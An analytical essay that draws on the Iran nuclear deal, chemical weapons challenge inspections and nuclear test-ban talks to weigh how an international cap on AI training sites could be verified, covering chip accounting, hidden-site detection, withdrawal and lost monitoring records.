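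EEAS's *Annex IV* sets out what the proposal had to contain, including the names of the buyer and seller, the intended use, and the place where Iran would use the goods, certified by an Iranian authority. The working group had up to 30 working days to decide. If one member objected, two members could refer the case to the full Joint Commission, which could approve it only by consensus, so every member had a veto. After delivery, the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used specialised nuclear goods, and the exporting government could check on goods that also have ordinary industrial uses.

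The Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel was never busy. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* counted 16 proposals by the middle of 2017, about two-thirds of them from Germany. They covered goods such as machine tools, carbon fibre and frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors, including those in centrifuges. By May 2025 the group that reviewed proposals had held 99 meetings and had none to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025). The United States had not taken part since May 2018. But the channel was useful even when idle, because any purchase of listed goods outside it was a violation, so an intelligence agency that traced a secret shipment of carbon fibre did not have to prove what Iran wanted it for.

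To build a covert plant, Iran would have had to get past several of these checks. Taking rotors from the declared stock would have left a gap in the inventory, and making new ones would have required undeclared machines and probably imported materials. Either way, Iran would also have needed uranium from outside the monitored chain. If a violator had a 70 percent chance of getting past each of three independent checks, the chance of getting past all three would be about 34 percent.

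That calculation assumes that the checks are independent, and they may not have been. In *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites*, the Bipartisan Policy Center accepted that inspectors would notice uranium or centrifuges missing from declared sites, but worried about a separate programme built with smuggled equipment and uranium. UN experts had reported in 2015 that Iran was still seeking key items abroad and had bought American-made equipment through China. A smuggling network good enough to bring in an undeclared flow-forming machine could probably have brought in the steel as well. The inventories would have been little use against such a programme, and detection would have depended on someone noticing the purchases or the building. Still, Iran would have had to keep smuggling successfully for years, which is much harder than doing it once.

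### The 24-day procedure

Supply records can raise a suspicion, but inspectors then have to look inside a building. Iran's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more access than ordinary safeguards do, already provided for visits at 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases. The IAEA drew up this type of agreement in the 1990s, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors. For places that Iran had not declared, the JCPOA added a procedure to stop arguments about access from dragging on:

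1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy the IAEA, it requests access in writing. The two sides then have 14 days to agree on a visit or on some other way of settling the matter.
3. If they fail, the Joint Commission has seven days to advise on what Iran must do. It decides by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members.
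4. Iran has three more days to comply.

Critics said the delay could be much longer than 24 days. The 14 days start only with the written request, and Alterman pointed out in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* that Iran had no deadline for the explanation that comes before it. Iran could plausibly claim it needed time to consult experts or visit a remote site. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54 days, because a government would have to go through a separate 30-day dispute process before it could punish a refusal.

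Another complaint was that the IAEA had to show Iran its reasons for seeking access to a suspected site. Most leads on hidden sites come from national intelligence agencies, which might withhold them if they expected Iran to see their evidence. The Bipartisan Policy Center also thought that inspectors would hesitate to follow up weak leads, since the only real penalty if Iran refused was to bring back UN sanctions, which would effectively end the agreement.

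The two sides were closer on what Iran could hide in that time. President Obama said that a nuclear plant was "not something you hide in a closet" and that nuclear material would leave traces. Olli Heinonen agreed, in an interview quoted in Hot Air's *24-day period for nuke inspections in Iran deal is challenged* (2015), that Iran could not erase a sizeable plant in three weeks. He was more worried about small-scale work, such as making uranium parts for a bomb. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader*, he recalled that Iran had refurbished and repainted two suspected sites before inspectors saw them. Hibbs and Persbo thought sampling would find uranium with high confidence if inspectors knew exactly where to look. A few centrifuges that had never held uranium, or weapons research that used none, might leave no traces, although intelligence agencies might notice the rush to move them.

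Experience mostly supports the defenders where uranium is involved. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from sampling the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites and got in only in August and September. Samples from both contained particles of processed uranium. The IAEA made these requests under other agreements with Iran, and it appears never to have used the 24-day procedure.

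Hibbs and Persbo argue that only countries like Iraq, after its defeat in 1991, have allowed the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that some critics wanted. A government that has not lost a war will insist on some right to object, so negotiators can only limit how long an objection delays a visit.

Negotiators required five votes to approve a visit so that Iran, Russia and China could not block one that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union all wanted. After the United States left in 2018, the Western members had only four votes. Annex IV still required five, so they would have needed a vote from Russia or China. A commission for an AI agreement would be safer with a threshold based only on the members still taking part.

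### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, on the site of a company that makes reactor fuel. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran wrote that inspectors could examine the design documents at the plant. The IAEA answered immediately that it would come the next day to read them and compare them with the building. The inspectors cancelled the visit after Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June.

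IAEA inspectors have never seen the plant. In February 2026, the agency asked Iran to arrange the postponed visit as soon as possible. It also told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Iran replied that the attacks had hit both the plant and the tunnels and that normal inspections were "untenable". According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency then offered to examine the design documents elsewhere, such as at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. Iran had still not given it access when the agency reported at the end of the month.

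Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned" and did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnels. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was also there. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* adds that some centrifuges probably survived the bombing, possibly at this plant.

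Even a very small plant could be dangerous now. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. By the usual formula, turning 49 kg of it into one bomb's worth takes about 62 SWU if the plant leaves waste at 20 percent. A cascade of 150 IR-6s could do that in a little over three weeks. The whole stock would be enough for nine bombs. The JCPOA's limits on stockpiles made hidden plants easier to find, because a plant that started from natural uranium would need thousands of IR-1s, or several hundred IR-6s, to be useful.

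Iran announced the Isfahan plant, which it had not done with Fordow while that site was hidden, but inspectors still cannot find it, partly because Iran's letter offered the design documents only at the plant itself. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring the declaration of a new site to include its coordinates, floor plans and power connection. Inspectors who lost access would then at least know which location to watch by satellite.

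### Challenge inspections and Syria

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land. It may negotiate the site's boundary, but it must give some access within 108 hours of their arrival. The process therefore takes about five days at most, compared with 24 or more under the JCPOA. During the talks, the accused state must record the vehicles leaving the site, and inspectors may watch the exits.

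Under the JCPOA, inspectors needed five votes out of eight to overcome an Iranian refusal, whereas a chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. A suspected state would therefore need broad support to block a visit.

No member is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most likely because the accuser has a lot to lose. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can say they have cleared it and may demand an inspection in return. The accuser also has to reveal some of what it knows. Members have quieter options, such as asking for an explanation privately or asking the OPCW to clarify the matter. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. But the longer members go without requesting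 one, the more hostile the first request will look.

Syria was the obvious candidate. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to examine gaps in the declaration, and by late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and settled only seven. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Members responded with fact-finding missions and, in 2021, by suspending Syria's voting rights.

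The team could visit sites, take samples and interview Syrian officials, which was enough to show that the declaration was wrong but not to find what was missing. Finding it became much easier only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor invited inspectors in. Inspectors were still destroying undeclared bombs in August 2026. Inspectors can fairly often establish that a government is lying, but they may not be able to find everything it is hiding unless it cooperates.

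### Finding a hidden AI site

The supply of AI chips is in some ways easier to track than the supply of centrifuges. Iran made rotors in small workshops that it could move. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories that cost billions of dollars, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that the chips need. Inspectors could count finished chips as they left the factories and monitor the machines that print the circuits, just as the IAEA counted rotor tubes and monitored flow-forming machines. China, which has its own AI chip industry, would have to admit inspectors to its factories too.

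The count would start late, though, because companies have already sold millions of chips and nobody has a complete list of who owns them. Suppose a country declares two million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99 percent of its true total. That would leave about 20,000 unaccounted for, enough for two hidden sites of 10,000. Even 99 percent would be a good result, given how poorly countries' records of ordinary chemical trade match.

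Chip smuggling shows how wrong the records might be. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips, with a middle estimate of 140,000, into China in the previous year despite American export controls. The width of the range is as informative as the middle estimate, because the number was this uncertain even though the chips were valuable, in demand and the subject of a large enforcement effort. But the estimate is better evidence of leaks in the supply than of hidden buildings, because many buyers presumably put the chips in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody needed to conceal from satellites.

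Power use makes a hidden AI site much easier to detect than a hidden enrichment plant. Modern centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so a plant making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year from natural uranium would draw about 30 kilowatts on average, as much as 25 American homes. Even if Iran's older machines used ten times as much, a site with 10,000 H100s would need more than 40 times as much power as the centrifuge plant. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove, often by evaporating water.

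| H100s | Racks | Power | Water needed if all cooling is by evaporation | Ordinary user of similar power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 1.4 MW | 50 tonnes a day | Large office building |
| 10,000 | 313 | 14 MW | 490 tonnes a day | Medium-sized factory |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | 140 MW | 4,900 tonnes a day | Large electric steelworks |
| 1,000,000 | 31,250 | 1,400 MW | 49,000 tonnes a day | More power than one large reactor produces |

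No well-tested figure exists for how large a hidden AI site could grow before another government noticed it, but the power figures suggest a rough answer. A thousand chips would not stand out among ordinary buildings. A government could probably hide 10,000 in a factory that already had a strong power supply, and with more effort perhaps a few tens of thousands. A site with 100,000 would need a large substation and extensive cooling equipment, which would be hard to explain in a place with no visible industry but might be disguised as a steelworks. A million chips would need their own power station. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, which raises the amount of computing that could be hidden, and even 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about a month.

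Satellites help most when someone knows where to look. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power use of large data centres partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but it studies sites already known from announcements, permit applications or press reports. A government could put the chips underground and cool them with river water. In a river with a flow of 100 cubic metres a second, 14 megawatts of heat would raise the temperature by only about 0.03°C. Electricity records would be harder to evade, because inspectors could compare what the power stations generate with what declared customers use. That would work only if the government handed over honest records for its grid, or if it could not easily supply the site from its own generators.

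Inspectors would need access much sooner than the 24 days allowed in Iran. Uranium particles survive months of cleaning, but chips leave no residue, and an operator could load 313 racks onto about 30 lorries. After 24 days, inspectors might find only an empty hall with a suspiciously large power supply. The trained model would be gone too, since copying it takes minutes. The chemical convention's five-day limit and monitoring of exits are better precedents, and satellites could photograph the site from the moment inspectors requested access. An agreement could also treat an undeclared hall with that much power and cooling as a violation even if it was empty, just as the JCPOA prohibited any enrichment plant outside Natanz.

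People may be a better source of information about hidden sites than any sensor. Exiles exposed Natanz, and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme stayed hidden until defectors revealed it, as Wasil and colleagues note. A large training site needs engineers, electricians and guards, many of whom could guess what the building was for. Fewer people know about a smaller site, and AI systems that do more of the engineering will reduce that number further.

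### How much doubt to accept

None of these methods would be enough alone, and the IAEA combines its own. About once a year, it judges each country as a whole by comparing what the government declares, what inspectors find, and other information such as trade data, news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests borrowing tools from this process for AI, without arguing for or against an international AI agency. Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools, assessing whether each has an AI equivalent and how hard it would be to introduce.

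Krawec judges the IAEA's database of public information the easiest measure to copy. Software collects news, company announcements, social media posts and journal articles twice a day and labels each by country and subject. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the labels. A public version for AI would need no government's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reports by AI companies as moderately feasible. Full lists of the hardware in each data centre are rated least feasible, because no existing international body could demand them.

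The ranking is sensible but awkward for a site cap, because a cap depends on the hardware lists. A public database would work well for following companies that announce their data centres, but it would be poor at finding one that a government hides. Its main use would be to compare different kinds of evidence. For example, a country's chip imports might exceed its declared stock, while a utility builds a large substation beside an apparently empty warehouse and specialists in data-centre cooling move to the same town. None of these facts would prove much alone, but together they would justify a request for access.

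The IAEA acknowledges that it can conclude a country has no undeclared nuclear activity only where the Additional Protocol applies. By 2015 it had reached that conclusion for 65 of the 126 states with a protocol in force. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no hidden nuclear material or activities until Iran applies it again.

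Governments therefore have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes this lesson from the talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would sometimes require on-site inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. If 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and one was a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 6 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 14 percent chance. Seismologists could have improved those odds by choosing carefully, but there was no scientific basis for treating seven as adequate and three as worthless. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

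Opponents of a test ban also pointed to a real loophole. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and an American experiment in 1966 found that this could weaken the signal about seventyfold. Supporters emphasised how difficult it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the explosion. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with critics treating every imaginable hidden site as proof that an agreement is worthless. Closer monitoring gives more certainty but exposes more secrets, and governments then restrict what inspectors may see.

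Daley discusses an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, which would require less of governments than a cap. It would be meant to warn each side of the other's progress, so a missed site would mean a surprise. Under a cap, a missed site could give the country that hid it a lead over countries that had held back, so governments would probably tolerate less doubt about hidden sites. Daley also warns that if either side thought a lead in AI would be permanent, it might not want any agreement.

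Daley recommends that governments start testing detection methods together before they commit to positions. A group of scientists did this for nuclear tests over two decades, and the later treaty banning all tests used much of their work. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he wants short rounds of testing that begin unofficially. In one useful trial, a government would hide a cluster of 10,000 chips on its own territory and let an ally's analysts look for it. Repeating the trial with clusters of different sizes would give negotiators some evidence of how large a site could be without being found.

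## Expiry, withdrawal and lost records

Governments that agree on a limit also have to decide how long it will last and what happens if one of them leaves. The JCPOA's limits were meant to last 10 to 25 years, but none lasted that long. The United States left in the third year, and Iran began breaking the limits in the fourth. By the seventh year, inspectors had lost records they cannot replace.

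### Limits with end dates

The negotiators set the limits on enrichment to expire before the monitoring. The periods in the table run from 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps. The table lists each end date alongside the situation just before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, based on figures the IAEA published that September.

| Provision | Due to end | Position in June 2025 |
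|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching, all IR-1s | January 2026 | More than 20,000 centrifuges of four models installed |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | January 2031 | Enrichment to 60 percent |
| At most 202.8 kg of enriched uranium (300 kg of hexafluoride) | January 2031 | About 9,875 kg |
| No enrichment at Fordow | January 2031 | Enrichment to 60 percent there |
| Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows | January 2036 | Ended in February 2021 |
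| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 | Ended in February 2021 |

Critics of the end dates said that Iran could follow every rule until the limits expired and then legally build an enrichment industry large enough to make a bomb in weeks. Iran's own long-term plan would have roughly tripled its capacity by year 13. Sanctions relief came near the start of the deal.

Defenders replied that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits that other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not face. Its promise not to build nuclear weapons and its ordinary safeguards agreement had no end date. After 2031, inspectors would still have monitored rotors for another five years and uranium ore for another ten, so a hidden plant would have been hard to supply even after legal enrichment had grown. The two sides mainly disagreed about what Iran would be like in the 2030s.

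Neither view was ever tested, and permanent limits might not have saved the agreement. According to *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026), President Trump gave the end dates as one reason for leaving, but he also objected to the inspection rules and to the deal's failure to address the armed groups that Iran supports.

### From compliance to war

In early 2018, three months before the United States left the agreement, Trump's own director of national intelligence publicly assessed that Iran was complying (Acton 2026, *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*). The IAEA reached the same conclusion in its quarterly reports. But those reports covered the limits in the agreement, and doubts were growing about Iran's past. In January 2018, Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian documents on earlier weapons research. The archive eventually led inspectors to a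 warehouse at Turquzabad, where they found particles of processed uranium that Iran could not credibly explain.

Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. The JCPOA was a political commitment, not a treaty, so he did not need Congress to agree. Iran stayed within the main limits until the first anniversary of the withdrawal, then began dropping its commitments one at a time. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile cap and, a few days later, the 3.67 percent enrichment ceiling. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, within days of announcing that it would. It said in January 2020 that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent.

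Inspectors kept their full access until 23 February 2021, so for about 19 months other governments knew which limits Iran was breaking and by how much. That day Iran ended all the extra inspections and stopped applying its Additional Protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, it left the IAEA's cameras and instruments running but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over at an unspecified date (Institute for Science and International Security, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, 2021). In June 2022 it removed the equipment.

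Ordinary safeguards continued at the enrichment plants, and in early 2023 inspectors at Fordow detected uranium enriched to 83 percent. But between February 2021 and June 2025, Iran tripled its installed centrifuges and increased their total capacity eightfold, according to *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran* (Ruhe 2026), written for JINSA.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return.

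The return of UN sanctions undid that progress. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the JCPOA, any remaining party could complain of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then come back after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this power before it was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that this led Iran to stop cooperating except at a power reactor and a research reactor. Iran declared the Cairo agreement dead on 20 November.

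The sanctions mechanism worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China would have vetoed any new penalty. But it could be used only once, and the Europeans were under pressure to use it before it expired. An AI agreement would need smaller penalties that governments could impose and lift repeatedly.

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire in April. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war, in which Iran repeated its promise never to "procure or develop nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The memorandum allowed 60 days to negotiate a nuclear deal.

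Iran also agreed to keep its nuclear programme at the "status quo", which the memorandum didn't define. Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment, favours diplomacy but thought this vagueness dangerous. Digging out uranium trapped by the bombing might count as a clean-up or as a violation. A 2003 deal with Britain, France and Germany collapsed within a year because the parties disagreed about whether Iran's promise to suspend "enrichment" covered making centrifuge parts. The JCPOA was more detailed, at 159 pages.

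The memorandum failed before the parties agreed on what it meant. American forces struck Iran on 7 and 8 July, citing Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and again on 13 consecutive nights from 11 July, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026). Trump said on 8 July that the memorandum was over, and the 60-day deadline passed on 17 August without a deal.

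On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers the Council unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto. Iran says it will accept inspections only as part of a wider agreement. On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal, and he took his vice-president, JD Vance, off the negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). A week later, the IAEA's head told the board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power reactor in the last quarter, according to Murphy.

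### Two gaps in the record

Inspectors have continuity of knowledge when they have an unbroken record from a verified starting count to the present. Suppose inspectors in Iran count 1,000 rotors in a store, lose access for a year to the workshop that makes them, and then count 1,500. Iran may have made 500 rotors in that year, or it may have made 1,500 and hidden 1,000. A new count, however careful, establishes only the minimum number that Iran has.

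The IAEA says it will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran made, or how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Schiff, who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and wants strict inspections, cites an estimate that Iran would have more than 1,300 advanced centrifuges unaccounted for if it made 10 percent more centrifuges between February 2021 and May 2025 than it installed at declared sites. By the usual formula, 1,300 IR-6 centrifuges could turn Iran's whole stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent into weapon-grade material in about 24 days.

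Schiff treats the missing uranium as a separate gap, because inspectors lost track of it much later. When the bombing began, the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Ruhe writes that the agency could not verify Iran's total stocks for four years before the war. That may be fair for the total, but it understates what inspectors knew about the most dangerous part. Rauf says the IAEA also still has an accurate count of the tagged storage cylinders from the weeks before the attack, sorted by quantity and enrichment level. Inspectors therefore have a good figure for uranium to compare with whatever they find.

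Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent will be hard to find. It would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres wide. Some may lie under rubble, among unexploded bombs and toxic chemicals, and some may have escaped as gas. If Iran said a cylinder had burst, inspectors might have no way to check. They could recover 90 percent of the stock and still be missing 44 kg, close to the 49 kg needed for one bomb.

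Even an honest Iranian government might be unable to account for everything. The strikes probably destroyed records, Israel has killed senior scientists, and Iran presumably kept parts of the programme secret from its own officials. Inspectors have also never seen inside Pickaxe, a mountain near Natanz where Iran has been digging since 2020. Grossi said that when he asked what the site was for, Iran told him it was none of his business.

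### Before a deal or after it

Ruhe wants Iran to declare everything and let inspectors check it before negotiations begin. His list includes every centrifuge and component, all uranium, whatever is inside Pickaxe, and past weapons research. He complains that the JCPOA never required a full centrifuge inventory, although it did require one of rotor tubes and bellows. He admits that Iran is very unlikely to accept his terms, and that more bombing, his alternative, would reduce the uncertainty without removing it.

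Schiff would have put the baseline inside the deal, with sanctions relief granted as inspectors reached bombed sites and checked uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*, by Kelsey Davenport, is the most flexible of the three. Davenport, who favours diplomacy, wrote before the memorandum. She proposed starting with a framework agreement that set firm dates for Iran's reports and left detailed procedures for later. She also suggested an early count of centrifuges and tighter rules wherever inspectors found gaps. For example, if they could not account for some of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, they would watch the remaining centrifuges more closely, since the uranium and the centrifuges are each of little use for a bomb without the other.

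Davenport's approach seems the most workable, because Iran gains bargaining power from uncertainty and has little reason to give it up in advance. But it also carries the risk, described by Acton, of leaving hard questions to talks that may never happen. The JCPOA's negotiators did not face this choice, because IAEA inspectors were already working at Iran's declared plants in 2015 and the talks could start from figures that both sides accepted. Governments considering an AI site cap could count chips well before they agreed on a limit, when they would have little to lose from a count.

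### What Iran could undo

Iran reversed some of the JCPOA's restrictions in days and others in years. The limits at Fordow were the quickest to reverse, because Iran had kept more than a thousand centrifuges there, some still spinning. Reinstalling the stored IR-2m centrifuges took longer, but Iran had begun within months of its first breach.

The uranium that Iran gave up was much harder to replace. Iran had cut its stock from about 10,000 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride to under 300 kg. If all the gas it gave up was enriched to 3.67 percent, replacing it would take about 30,000 SWU, or nearly seven years' work for the 5,060 permitted IR-1s. Iran later built a larger stock, but that took almost six years and far better centrifuges. Ruhe objects that Iran received 137 tonnes of natural uranium in exchange, enough feed for 12 to 20 bombs. That is a real drawback, but Iran still had to do all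 the enrichment again.

Iran also had to remove the core vessel of its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and make the vessel permanently unusable by filling its tubes with concrete. Iran later claimed that it had secretly bought a replacement, so destroying equipment permanently limits a program only if inspectors also know about any spares.

### A treaty without an end date

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no expiry date. A member may leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but none has. The treaty's biggest changes are also hard to reverse. Members declared 97 plants that had made chemical weapons, destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful work. A converted plant must be no easier to use for weapons than an ordinary chemical plant, and inspectors may visit it for ten years after conversion.

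Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention with stockpiles had to destroy them in stages, so that no country disarmed far ahead of the others. The original schedule required them to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous weapons within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. Several countries missed the ten-year deadline, and the United States finished only in 2023.

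Permanent limits were easier to accept for nerve agents than for centrifuges, because nerve agents have almost no commercial use. Permanence also doesn't guarantee that members comply. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops.

An AI agreement could make the duty to declare sites and admit inspectors permanent, as the chemical convention does, but set the number of chips allowed at a site for perhaps a year at a time. A ten-year cap would make little sense, because with algorithms improving sixfold a year, missing even one annual revision would cut a year's warning to about two months. The agreement would therefore need a default for years when governments could not agree on a new cap. The safer default would lower the cap automatically unless they voted to keep it.

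### Chips above the cap

A country that joined an AI agreement with more chips than the cap allowed could store, disable or destroy the surplus. Storage would become riskier over time, though it looks like the easy compromise, as it did for Iran's centrifuges. Stored chips would lose value to their owner, but better algorithms would make them more useful for cheating. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, chips stored for three years could train a dangerous model about 200 times as fast as when they went into storage.

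Governments might still want to store their surplus chips at first, in case the other side cheated. A sensible schedule could allow a year of storage and then require both sides to crush the chips in matching batches. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed their weapons this way, though much more slowly. At the price Scher and colleagues give, destroying 200,000 H100s would cost owners about $6 billion, so governments would probably have to compensate them.

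Disabling chips could be cheaper if it left them useful for other work. Manufacturers already switch off parts of a chip permanently by blowing fuses inside it. A chip that lost its fast links this way could still run small models for customers, but it would be much less useful in a large training run. Unplugging cables instead would be easy to reverse, just as Fordow was easy to restart. Nobody has shown that blowing fuses would work on chips already in data centres, so this method may suit only new ones.

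Hidden chips wear out, and Meta's record of faults during its Llama 3 training suggests that at most about 9 percent fail each year. At that rate, without replacements, about 6,100 of 10,000 hidden chips running constantly would still work after five years. Better algorithms would make up for that loss within months, so governments could not just wait for missing chips to stop mattering.

### What the sensors should do when a party leaves

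Iran's recordings from 2021 show the risk of using instruments that store their data on the host's territory. An AI site's meters and electronic seals should send their readings abroad immediately, so that a government that left the agreement could stop new data but not withhold old data. A sudden stop in the readings would also serve as an alarm. Copies of the site's inventory and cabling plans would have to be kept where the host could not reach them, which owners would resist more than keeping them under seal on site.

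Recounting the chips after a gap would be easier than recounting centrifuges, because inspectors could compare serial numbers with the factories' sales records. But a correct count would not show whether the site had finished a large training run during the gap.

An agreement could also require a party to give notice before leaving, with the cap and inspections in force until the notice ran out. A 90-day notice period would add to the 290 days that a site limited to 10,000 chips needs for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A government in a hurry might ignore the notice period, but that would be a clear breach. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. Such chips would help enforce the notice period, but every government would worry that a rival could disable the chips its hospitals use.

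Iran has also accused inspectors of helping the United States and Israel choose targets. Whether or not that is true, an AI agreement would need a list of sites with coordinates and floor plans, and that list would help an attacker. Governments that fear an attack may ask for a promise not to strike declared sites. The IAEA's members have condemned attacks on peaceful nuclear plants since the 1980s, but that did not protect Iran's plants.

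### Would an "IAEA for AI" help?

Several people have proposed an international agency that would inspect large data centres as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the strikes of June 2025, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, supports the idea but doubts that it would prevent a crisis. He writes that "bombs are still falling" even though the IAEA had access and credibility, and few people disputed its main findings about Iran.

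Brundage thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material because so few companies can make them. He is less confident that inspectors could verify smaller facts. They can't see whether a country has decided to build a weapon, for example, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had. An AI inspector could follow the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the top thousand, and might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature. Brundage also thinks some breakouts could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he says nobody knows yet. A site cap would help with breakouts that depend on a large training run, but not with those that need only a changed setting.

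Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, reached a similar view before the strikes. The IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish, so the outcome depends on the major powers. One of them can leave an agreement, as the United States did, or shield an ally, as Russia did when it blocked tougher action against Syria. Wasil concludes that governments should expect compliance to rise and fall, and should use an AI agreement to gain time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, for research on controlling advanced AI.

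By that standard the JCPOA achieved something. Its main limits held for about three and a half years. For most of that time, by the official estimate, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months. Brundage thinks it plausible that the 2025 crisis would not have happened if the agreement had still been in place. The opposing case is that Iran kept its knowledge and its best machines, and ended up closer to a bomb than before. But it made most of that progress after the United States had left the agreement, so this is weak evidence against the limits.

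Iran's centrifuge limits lasted three and a half years, far less than Wasil hopes for, and a cap of the same length would achieve less in AI. Iran's permitted centrifuges were no better at the end than at the start. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year under an AI site cap, after three and a half years each chip could do the training work that took about 500 chips at the start.
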